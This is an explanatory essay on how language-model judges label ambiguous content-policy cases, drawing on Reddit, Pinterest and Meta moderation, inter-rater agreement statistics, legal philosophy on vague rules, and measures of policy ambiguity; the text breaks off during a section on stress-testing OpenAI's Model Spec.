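# When model judges decide where a content policy's boundary lies

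## Content policies, labels and the models that now apply them

A content policy is a written rule about what content a service allows. Social media platforms write policies for what their users post, and AI developers write them for what people may ask a chatbot and what it may answer. A rater, who may be a person or software, checks each item against the policy and gives it a label, usually "violates" or "does not violate".

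For years the raters were mostly people, backed by fairly crude software. Platforms now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for more and more of the work. A model judge is a language model that receives a policy and an item and returns a label. Some companies use a panel of several model judges and combine their labels, usually by majority vote.

Most items are easy to label, and it hardly matters who labels them. It matters more for boundary cases, which are items that careful readers of the same policy label differently or cannot decide on. These items still need a label, and that label often becomes part of the ground truth, the set of answers a company treats as correct when it scores its reviewers and software. If a model judge supplies the label, it in effect determines where the policy's boundary lies.

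### A rule and three comments

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Many of them use AutoModerator, a program that removes posts containing listed words or patterns. Sometime before December 2022, it removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" and continued "i think i'll keep my body fat percentage up until spring". The word "europoor", slang that mocks Europeans as poor, had triggered the subreddit's keyword filter for racism. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues cite this comment in *The Gray Area* (2026) as an example of the keyword removals that people overturn on review. They studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, in which moderators contradicted each other or a bot in about one case in seven.

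Suppose the subreddit's rule reads, "No racism, including slurs and attacks on people for their ethnicity or national origin." The invented comment "Europeans are vermin and someone should drive them off this site" plainly violates this rule, and another, "I lift three times a week and eat more in winter," plainly complies with it.

The europoor comment is harder to judge. One moderator might point out that the word is a term of contempt for people from a particular place, and that the rule has no exception for jokes. Another might answer that the writer is mocking only themselves, so nobody is being attacked. A third, who has seen the word in abusive threads for months, might want it removed no matter who uses it.

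### From word lists to written policies

AutoModerator's error is typical of the oldest kind of automated moderation, which matches letters regardless of meaning. In the same logs, a filter for a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because it matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched".

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms then trained classifiers, statistical models that learn from large numbers of human labels to predict what a reviewer would decide. A classifier handles varied wording better, but it learns the policy only through examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. The first moderation tools built on language models had the same limit. OpenAI's omni-moderation, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, all use a fixed list of harm categories.

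Newer models take the policy as part of their input, so a platform can rewrite a rule and have the same model apply the new text the same day, without retraining. Zentropi, the company where Chakrabarti and Willner work, makes one such model, CoPE. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) is another. Anyone can download its weights, and it reasons through several steps before giving a label.

AI developers also need such tools to enforce their own rules, and they place safety classifiers such as ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard around a chatbot to check its inputs and outputs. The boundary cases are different but difficult for the same reason. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and a rule against "assisting self-harm" does not specify which to assume.

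According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms mostly forbid their frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams write black-and-white internal rules so that hundreds of reviewers will apply the same labels, and they keep adding clauses as new edge cases appear. The rules often specify when reviewers should escalate an item to specialists, but specialists are slow and can review only a tiny fraction of decisions. A model judge therefore usually replaces a person who was following a long rulebook under time pressure.

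### From policy text to label, and what the label is for

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the image-sharing platform Pinterest gives an unusually complete account of how it gets labels from a model. Policy experts, who write a policy or are trained to interpret it authoritatively, first review a description of the policy. Engineers then put the description into a prompt with the item's images, title and text. The policy takes up about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), and each image about 400. The model returns a label, a brief reason and a statement of its confidence.

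Before Pinterest relies on those labels, it tests the same model and prompt on a golden set, a fixed collection of items that policy experts have already labelled. The model and prompt together must reach a minimum score. Pinterest also compares the resulting measurements with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers, and uses the labels only if the differences stay within limits set for that policy.

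For the europoor comment, the prompt might contain the subreddit's name, description and rules, and the comment itself. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models these four pieces of information and asked each whether to approve or remove the comment. The prompt left out the rest of the conversation, the writer's history and how that community uses the word. With so little context, a model could return "violates: derogatory term for Europeans" or "does not violate: self-deprecating joke", and either reason would sound plausible.

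The use of a label depends on who requested it. The most familiar use is deciding whether to remove a comment. If the label is wrong, one person has a grievance and perhaps a right of appeal.

Platforms also use labels to measure how common violations are. Pinterest's pipeline exists only for this purpose, and its labels trigger no action against any post or user. Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content on a given day. If θ is the true share, r the proportion of violations that the model judge catches, and f its false positive rate (the share of permitted items that it labels as violations), then

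measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When violations are rare, the second term dominates. If 1,000 of every million views go to violating content, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest, it adds 999 false detections, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. When Pinterest's policy experts reviewed such false detections, they typically found material close to the policy line, and seldom harmless pictures. A small number of boundary cases can therefore greatly change the measured rate.

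A third use of labels is to train classifiers. If the europoor comment is labeled "violates" in the training data, the classifier will tend to flag similar comments without anyone consulting the rule again.

The fourth use is scoring, where the label becomes the answer key. Alipour and colleagues treated the last moderator action on each comment as ground truth because that decision stood on the site. If the last action restored the europoor comment, every model that would have removed it was marked wrong, but the same models would have been marked right if a stricter moderator had removed it an hour later.

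### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Before asking which rater is correct, a team can ask how far its raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because most items are harmless and two people who hardly read them will still match most of the time. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Here two moderators have labelled the same 100 comments (the numbers are invented):

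| | Second moderator: violates | Second moderator: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator: violates | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First moderator: does not violate | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them says "violates" 15% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both say it on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of comments and both say "does not violate" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which makes a chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that could remain after chance:

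κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second moderator instead approved every comment without reading it, the two would still agree on 85 comments out of 100, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 0.85, so kappa would be 0.

In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, a companion paper to the prevalence study, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, and use it to trigger a review. A high kappa does not show that raters are applying the policy correctly, because kappa compares raters only with one another. If raters agree with each other but score badly against the golden set, they are all misreading the policy in the same way.

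### Pinterest's pyramid, and its move to model labels

One source of labels therefore has to rank above the others. Tian and colleagues describe Pinterest's ranking, the "Pyramid of Truth". The policy's writers are at the top and have the final say on what it means. Next are highly trained subject-matter experts, who label the golden set and settle disagreements over it, followed by leads, experienced reviewers who check the work of the rest. The base consists of the most plentiful sources of labels, which are large teams of human reviewers, language models and older classifiers. Labels from lower levels are less trusted and cost less.

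Pinterest uses a golden set to make the most of its scarce expert labels. Software picks the items for experts to label next, favouring content unlike anything already in the set. Pinterest deliberately includes more rare and difficult content than its users normally see, so a rater's error rate on the golden set will not match its error rate on ordinary traffic. Each version of the set is fixed once published. Tian and colleagues write that trustworthy labels of this kind remove ambiguity. In a boundary case, such labels can do this only because a person with authority has picked one reading of the policy.

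Pinterest used a golden set for adult content to compare its raters. The figures below are percentage-point differences from a single non-expert human reviewer.

| Rater | Accuracy | Share of violations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt tuned for few false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
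| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

These models date from 2025, and Pinterest has since moved to newer ones. Its production system also combines raters in ways the comparison leaves out, so the numbers are a poor guide to how well the system works today. The two GPT-5 rows use the same model and policy, but changing the prompt changed the share of violations caught by almost 24 points. The wording of an internal prompt that users never see therefore affected which content was judged to break the policy.

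Three human reviewers did better than one on every measure in the table, but they cost too much to use every day, so Pinterest replaced them with model labels for measuring prevalence. Tian and colleagues report that this cut costs more than thirtyfold and gave results ten times sooner. Dobi and colleagues report a cost saving of more than tenfold and a speed-up of about fifteenfold. The figures may differ because the baselines do. The change let Pinterest measure prevalence daily instead of occasionally, and it now labels more than a million items a day. People still relabel a random sample of the model's work, and Pinterest periodically reruns the golden set to catch drift.

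### Reddit and Meta in 2026

Pinterest's model labels feed a dashboard, but Reddit has begun to let model judges act on posts directly. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, a tool launched in August in which language models judge whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators still write the rules and choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to their review queue, filters it or removes it outright. They can also test a rule on old posts before turning it on.

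A model that judges intent should not remove the europoor comment just for matching a keyword, but its task is harder. AutoModerator's word list was crude, but any moderator could open it and see why the comment had been removed. A model that enforces the intent of a racism rule has to work out what the moderators meant by racism, possibly in a case they never considered. Moderators can inspect logs of what the tool did and why, but only after the model has made its judgment.

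Rules Hub was still far from universal. Reddit had tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to newly created ones, with a wider release due later in the year. The company said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated subreddits. It eventually wants Rules Hub and two related tools to take over enforcement from AutoModerator, but has promised to leave current arrangements alone until the replacements are proven, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The design company ZURB reported on its blog that one moderator had complained on r/modnews, a subreddit for moderators, that the tool could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. That is only one moderator's account, but a Reddit vice-president also conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing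 AutoModerator.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved faster. In June 2026 the company said that AI already did half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Meta aimed to pass 90% for certain content formats by the end of the year, with language models handling the great majority of posts and advertisements, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

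Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarised objections that some Meta employees had raised with the Guardian in November. The employees said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that users struggled to reach anyone who could resolve complicated cases. One employee called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions and decisions about policy.

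Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests, the newer systems made on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual violations. Users could still appeal.

Both accounts could be true. An average includes many easy items, and a system can improve on those while getting worse at the awkward ones that employees hear about. But the 13 percent also depends on what counted as the right answer, which Meta left out of the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes. Someone must already have that answer before anyone can count a mistake or an "actual" violation.

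Suppose that, on 1,000 test items, human reviewers made 100 mistakes and the AI system made 87, or 13 percent fewer. On some items, like the europoor comment, the reviewer and the system disagree and the answer key matches the system's label. Changing the key on one such item removes a mistake from the reviewers' count and adds one to the system's, so the gap narrows by two. After seven such changes, the humans have made fewer mistakes. A different policy expert, panel of reviewers or model could easily label seven boundary cases in a thousand the other way. Whether Meta's systems made fewer mistakes can therefore depend on whose labels serve as the answer key.

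## What the correct label for an ambiguous case could be

A team that wants an answer key for boundary cases has to decide what makes an answer right. It can first set aside disagreements between raters that have nothing to do with the policy.

### Why raters differ

A moderator who skims the europoor comment, sees an unfamiliar slur and clicks "violates" has made a mistake, and would probably change the label on a second look. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reserves the word "error" for label differences like this one, which come from lapses such as inattention. Collecting more labels and taking the majority reduces these errors. If each rater mislabels one item in ten, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of items and a majority of five on 0.9%.

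Adding more moderators helps less when they all lack the same context. A hundred moderators who see only the comment still can't be sure that its writer is European. Among cases where the Reddit logs gave a reason for the moderation, Alipour and colleagues found that trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Whether a comment is trolling depends on what the writer intended, which is often unclear from the words.

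Showing raters more context helps with some ambiguous cases, but not all. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, describe a workflow by Chen and Zhang that separated raters who were individually unsure from raters who were sure but disagreed with each other. Extra context helped the unsure raters, and deliberation helped those who disagreed. Treating every item the same way tended to reduce either uncertainty or disagreement while making the other worse.

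Some raters have all the information they need about an item and still disagree because the rule is vague. The subreddit's imagined rule forbids "attacks on people for their ethnicity or national origin" and leaves open whether a writer can attack themselves. Rules for AI systems can be vague too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to run an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The researchers told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby. The wording of the law supports both locking the couple in and letting them out, and GPT-4 did both. It locked them in at first, but when the researchers said that time had passed, it eventually let them out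 on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

More labels will show how readers divide over vague wording, but only redrafting can remove the vagueness. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, warn that redrafting can also hide disagreement. One set of guidelines for labelling sentences took more than a year to write and required annotators to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington as placing her in Washington. They found that such precision removed disagreement without improving the labels, because it forced people to make choices they did not believe were right. This finding applies only partly to content policies. A person's location is a fact that guidelines cannot change, but moderators are entitled to decide that every use of a slur breaks their rule.

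Finally, two moderators may read the rule the same way, know the whole thread and still disagree, because one thinks any use of the word normalizes contempt for Europeans and the other thinks people should be allowed to joke about themselves. Conflicts of values like this are common. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that in tasks such as spotting toxic comments, misinformation or disease, up to a third of expert annotators disagree over an average example.

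More labels only measure such a conflict more precisely, and only up to a point. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers to a sentence settled at 15 to 20 raters and looked the same with 50. Collecting more labels can therefore overcome only one of the four causes, carelessness. Yet Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025 at seven research venues and argue that, under the usual idea of ground truth, all disagreement counts as technical noise.

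### What the author meant

Pinterest ranks its policy's writers above all other raters, which makes sense if a rule means what its author meant by it. A policy is an instruction, and the natural way to clarify an instruction is to ask whoever gave it. This view explains how reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. It also explains why an item's correct label can change from "does not violate" to "violates" without anyone having made a mistake. When Pinterest revises a policy, experts relabel the golden set under the new text, and the team identifies which labels have changed. Tian and colleagues considered the usual alternative, estimating the truth statistically from many raters, but chose expert labels.

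For the europoor comment, one would ask the moderators who wrote the racism rule. If they had discussed self-mockery at the time, their answer would settle the label. If they had not, there may be no earlier decision to report. In *No Right Answer?*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) imagined a legislature that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and nobody knows whether that makes it sacrilegious. Few legislators had the question in mind when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it. Asking what they would have wanted if they had considered the case may also produce an even split. A moderator who answers today, after years of abusive threads, may also mistake a new decision for a memory.

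### How a stated population judges it

On one view, whether a comment counts as a slur or an attack depends on how people hear it, so a comment attacks Europeans if the relevant people take it as an attack. The correct label is then whatever a stated population would say. Plank argues for keeping every rater's label instead of reducing them to one, because a question such as whether a comment is toxic can have several plausible answers.

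Aroyo and Welty add a reason to doubt that experts would do better. They asked medical experts and ordinary online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and the workers' most popular answer matched theirs on 95% of those. Experts were also more likely to see a relation that the sentence didn't state, because they knew it was true. Similarly, a policy expert who has seen "europoor" in abusive threads could read abuse into a harmless use of it.

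If majority opinion sets the label, the difficulty is choosing whose opinions to count. Suppose that 20% of the subreddit's European members and 55% of its American members think the comment breaks the rule. A majority of the Europeans would keep it, and a majority of the Americans would remove it. Polling every member is still a choice of population, because the result depends on how many Europeans and Americans belong to the subreddit.

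Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets a moderator explicitly choose whose judgments decide a label. Their model learns how each rater in a dataset labels comments. The moderator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the software picks matching raters and predicts how each would vote. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, they gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as much representation as a large existing dataset did, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times as much. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of items. The dataset's majority vote therefore also reflected a choice of jury, made by whoever recruited the raters.

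If a population's judgment is to set the correct label, people must also be asked a clear question. Finding a comment offensive is different from judging that it breaks a particular rule, and a rule that protects a minority may exist because most people find abuse of that minority harmless.

### What a procedure finally decides

A company can treat the last decision in a recognised procedure as the correct label, which avoids guessing at intentions or running polls. Every item then has one label that anyone can look up, and it matches the decision applied to the person who wrote the comment. The europoor comment counts as permitted because a human moderator overturned the filter.

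Alipour and colleagues used this standard, and their logs give some reason to trust it. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last. When one human moderator reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. This difference in experience is small, but it suggests that who makes the final decision is not random.

*Venire* (2024), a system by Koshy and colleagues that sends difficult comments to several moderators, shows how a procedure's decisions become the standard for grading other people's answers. Its practice exercise asked raters whether comments broke a rule of the subreddit r/ChangeMyView. One commenter had mentioned a law degree and expressed surprise that someone else had managed to create a Reddit account. Moderators had removed this comment, so raters who called it a violation saw the message "Good job!" The others had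 to change their answer before they could continue, and had no way to argue that the moderators were wrong.

On a strict procedural view, the final decision is correct because it is final. A moderator who reconsiders then has no mistake to find, and the outcome of an appeal is correct only because it came later. The strict view also doesn't limit who decides, so a company could make a panel of models the final stage, and the panel's labels would be correct by definition. It is safer to treat the final decision as evidence of the right label.

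### No correct label until someone decides

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all, but that it also has a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Because the facts do not come "neatly labeled", whoever applies the rule must make a decision the rule does not dictate, and take responsibility for it.

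The europoor comment fits this description because it shares a contemptuous word with the standard case of racism but has no victim other than its writer. A moderator who knew all the facts and every dictionary definition of "attack" would still have to decide how to label it. Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary, because one can be sounder than another if it better reflects what the rule ought to achieve, though logic alone cannot prove that it is sounder.

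Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that Hart was wrong about the easy cases too. People know at once that a noisy car must stay out of the park because they can see what the rule is for, and the meaning of "vehicle" contributes little to that judgment. Suppose some citizens want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sums up Fuller's position as the claim that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

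Fuller's other example is closer to content moderation. A law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the passenger slept, but the law was surely aimed at the other man. The europoor comment is like the dozing passenger, because it contains the forbidden word without the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The man with the blanket is like the comment "Funny how the thefts began when those families moved in," which contains no slur. Reddit's Rules Hub follows Fuller's approach and judges posts by a rule's intent.

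Fuller's reply shrinks the penumbra but doesn't eliminate it, because a rule's purpose settles a case only when everyone agrees on the purpose or when all the possible purposes give the same answer. Fuller mentions two possible aims for the park rule, quiet and pedestrian safety, and either would exclude a noisy car. A bicycle is quiet but can knock someone down, so the two aims give different answers. The racism rule could likewise exist to protect members from insults, which would allow the europoor comment, or to keep contemptuous words out of the subreddit, which would forbid it.

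Dworkin went further and argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer. He thought vague words do not make the law unclear, because lawyers have ways to decide what effect those words should have. A court could hold that a vague law changes nothing except in the cases it indisputably covers. More ambitiously, it could look for the principles that best justify all the settled law and ask which answer they support. Dworkin compared this with a game in which readers of *David Copperfield* argue over facts that Dickens left out. One answer can fit the rest of the novel better than another, even if nobody can prove it. For a few questions, such as David's blood type, the novel gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

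A subreddit's past decisions could support an answer in the same way. If its moderators have always left up jokes that Americans make about being American, and removed the same jokes when they target someone else, the best account of those decisions favours keeping the europoor comment, even if the rule doesn't mention self-mockery.

Dworkin accepts that ties are more likely in an immature legal system with few settled rules. So the argument is more convincing for a large platform with a long rulebook and years of decisions than for a new subreddit with eight short rules. A model judge may also not be given the material that would break a tie. Alipour and colleagues, for example, gave the models they tested none of the subreddits' past decisions.

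Dworkin also argues from logic. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid", with no third status between them. Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) calls this argument a preliminary step in Dworkin's case. A form that offers only "violates" and "does not violate" also leaves no third status, but the argument is weak for content labels because a company chose those two options and could add a third.

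Hart's view seems right for the items that remain ambiguous after a team has supplied the context, consulted the writers and looked at past decisions. Those items may be few, and they do not make the policy empty, since nobody doubts that the rule covers the comment calling Europeans vermin. Timothy Endicott's *Are there any rules?* argues that a community can disagree deeply about what its law requires and still have a system of rules.

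### Whether a panel sets the boundary

Suppose a company uses a panel of model judges to do its labelling. The argument that the panel then decides where the policy's boundary lies has three premises.

1. The policy's text does not fix a label for some items.
2. The company records the panel's output as the label for those items.
3. It scores later raters and models against those labels.
4. So the panel sets the policy's boundary on those items.

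Dworkin supplies the best objection to the first premise. A company could add a sentence to its policy telling raters to permit anything that does not clearly violate it, and the text would seem to fix a label for every doubtful item. But raters would still have to decide which items are doubtful. Dworkin concedes in a footnote that someone with such an instruction may still be unsure how to apply it, though he thinks this is a bigger problem for his opponents than for him. His other ways of finding a right answer draw on past decisions and political morality, which lie outside the text, so the premise holds even if he is right about them.

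The second premise is false of any item that a person later reviews. People at both Pinterest and Reddit check some of the models' work, so a defender of panels can fairly say that these companies still make the final decision. But Pinterest's model labels far more items than its experts could read, and an item that nobody reviews keeps the model's label. The premise therefore holds for most items.

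Plank challenges the third premise by showing that scoring need not use a single right answer. If three of five judges say "violates", the company can record 60% and reward a model for coming close to that figure. This would weaken the argument considerably, because a model would no longer be penalized for giving the minority's label some probability. However, Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against single labels, and a tool that removes posts has to turn 60% into a yes or no. The premise also fails where experts supply the correct labels. Pinterest's engineers can revise a prompt until it scores well enough against the experts' labels, so the experts shape what the model does. If a panel supplied the labels instead, the same process would fit each new prompt to the panel's judgments.

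The last objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. A scorer who writes down the wrong result does not change how many goals a team scored, and a panel that records the wrong label may only have misreported the policy. This is a good objection if a correct label already existed, whether in the author's intentions, a population's judgment or Dworkin's best justification. The panel can then be wrong, and someone could show that it is. Even so, users are subject to the effective policy, the rule that the labels in fact follow, which includes any uncorrected mistakes. If Hart is right about an item, there was no correct label to misreport, and the panel sets the policy for that item by labeling it.

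People chose the panel and wrote its prompt, but that doesn't make its decision about the europoor comment theirs. If only the panel has read the comment, nobody at the company has considered it. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a panel sets the boundary on items that the text leaves open and no person reviews, until someone with authority overrules it. Whether the panel should have that power is a separate question about legitimacy.

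### Two panels with perfect scores

Two companies could adopt the same policy, word for word, and appoint different panels to label the same 1,000 test items, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous. The panels might agree on every clear item and give opposite labels to every ambiguous one. If each company used its own panel's labels as its golden set, each panel would score 100% at its own company and 90% at the other.

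Now both companies test two new models, which label all the clear items correctly. Model X's labels match the first panel's on 70 of the ambiguous items, and model Y's match on 30.

| | First company's golden set | Second company's golden set |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 97% | 93% |
| Model Y | 93% | 97% |

The first company buys X and the second buys Y, and each can cite a four-point lead in accuracy. Neither the policy's text nor the 900 clear items give a reason to prefer either purchase. A company that asked the policy's writers, or polled a population it had named in advance, might find that one panel was closer to the truth. On the strict procedural view, each panel is right at its own company. On Hart's view, there was no correct label for either panel to find until it gave its own.

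Dworkin would doubt that two panels could agree on every clear case and still disagree on all the others. In a dense body of rules and decisions, the settled cases should favour one side at least some of the time. The thought experiment is most realistic for a short policy with few past decisions.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of one written constitution for AI agreed only 73% of the time. But two panels built from similar models might give the same label to nearly all of the 100 ambiguous items. Each panel would then also score close to 100% at the other company, and neither company would have any sign that those items were ambiguous.

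## Measuring a policy's ambiguity by how far its interpreters disagree

Vague rules are one cause of disagreement between raters, so disagreement can be used to measure a policy's ambiguity. If the same careful raters judge the same items and agree under one rule but disagree under another, the difference probably comes from the rules. A company could therefore look for the vague parts of its policy by finding the rules that competent raters interpret differently, without first deciding which rater is right.

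### Entropy across reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues, who put GPT-4 in charge of the imaginary elevator, turned this idea into a measure. They start from a set of "reasonable interpreters". An interpreter is reasonable if their reading relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and does not contradict itself. Each interpreter says whether a chatbot's answer complies with the rule. If a share p of them say that it does, their disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

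H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of the interpreters' verdicts is 0 when they all agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. The average entropy over many answers measures how ambiguous the rule is.

Nobody can assemble every reasonable interpreter, so the researchers used language models as stand-ins. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude and rephrased each one as a requirement. They then asked five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether answers in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied.

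For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations tested. The most disputed rule was that a response "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed about that rule on 94% of conversations, but on only 21% for a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

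This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and the chatbot supplies it, the chatbot neither recognises nor denies a right to equal treatment. Not mentioning freedom of thought can more easily count as "respecting" it.

The researchers then ran the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Average entropy ranged from 0.56 for a rule requiring caution to 0.81 for the equality rule.

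### Separating indecision from disagreement

These models had to answer yes or no, even if the rule gave them little reason to choose either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two abstract values mattered more, and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, they gave one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time. Forcing them to pick a value would have hidden this indecision. Requiring a yes or no could also hide indecision when models apply a policy, though that is a different task from ranking values.

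Dong and colleagues designed their measure, DELTA, to count indecision. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who says the policy permits the case and does not prohibit it scores 1, and one who says the opposite scores 0. A rater who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. For example, suppose a rule says students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A rater might answer no to both questions, because the rule does not prohibit this but does not clearly permit it either.

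If x is the average score across raters, the disagreement on that case is

d = 4x(1 − x).

The quantity 2x(1 − x) is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool conflict. It is at most one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a scale from 0 to 1. The doubled value equals the average of 4xₖ(1 − xₖ), where xₖ is one rater's score, plus four times the variance of the raters' scores. The first term measures indecision within raters, and the second measures differences between them.

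Suppose ten moderators judge the europoor comment in one of three ways:

| Ten moderators | x | d | Due to indecision | Due to differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 permit, 3 prohibit | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 4 permit, 6 undecided | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 10 undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the 7–3 split, entropy is 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits, close to the DELTA figure. The measures differ when all ten moderators are undecided. DELTA is then 1, its maximum, while entropy depends on which answers the form allows. If the form offers "cannot tell" and all ten choose it, entropy is 0, the same as if they had all agreed to permit the comment. If the form requires a yes or no, entropy depends on how they guess.

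Separating the two parts helps a team choose between the remedies that Chen and Zhang tested: deliberation when moderators split seven to three, and more context when all ten are undecided.

A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over a set of cases, so it depends heavily on which cases the team picks. A racism rule tested only on comments like the one calling Europeans vermin would score close to 0. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the scores as useful only for comparing policies that the same kind of raters have applied to the same cases.

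Collecting so many human judgments is expensive, so another version uses simulated raters. GPT-5 generates difficult cases and pairs of people with opposing views, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes a short account of each person's values and answers as that person would.

The researchers compared simulated and human raters in only one domain, university rules on free speech. They wrote 20 policies, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to language modelled on the legal test for incitement, and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. The simulated and human raters' rankings correlated at 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This correlation is high enough to make simulated raters useful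 for spotting policies worth reviewing, but too low for them to replace human raters.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. The researchers built another set of policies so that decisive-sounding wording would produce disputes, and the direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse order. The set was designed to fool such ratings, but it shows that a rule can sound firm and still divide the people who apply it.

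### Three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguity in a policy that a company actually uses. The policy was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user plainly favoured one value, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

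Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. The researchers scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it, and used the spread of the scores to measure how far the models disagreed. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

To see whether these disagreements pointed to problems in the Spec, the researchers gave answers from five OpenAI models to three model judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge received the whole Spec, the request and the answer, and labeled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. They counted both non-compliant and ambiguous labels as flags and used the majority decision of the three judges.

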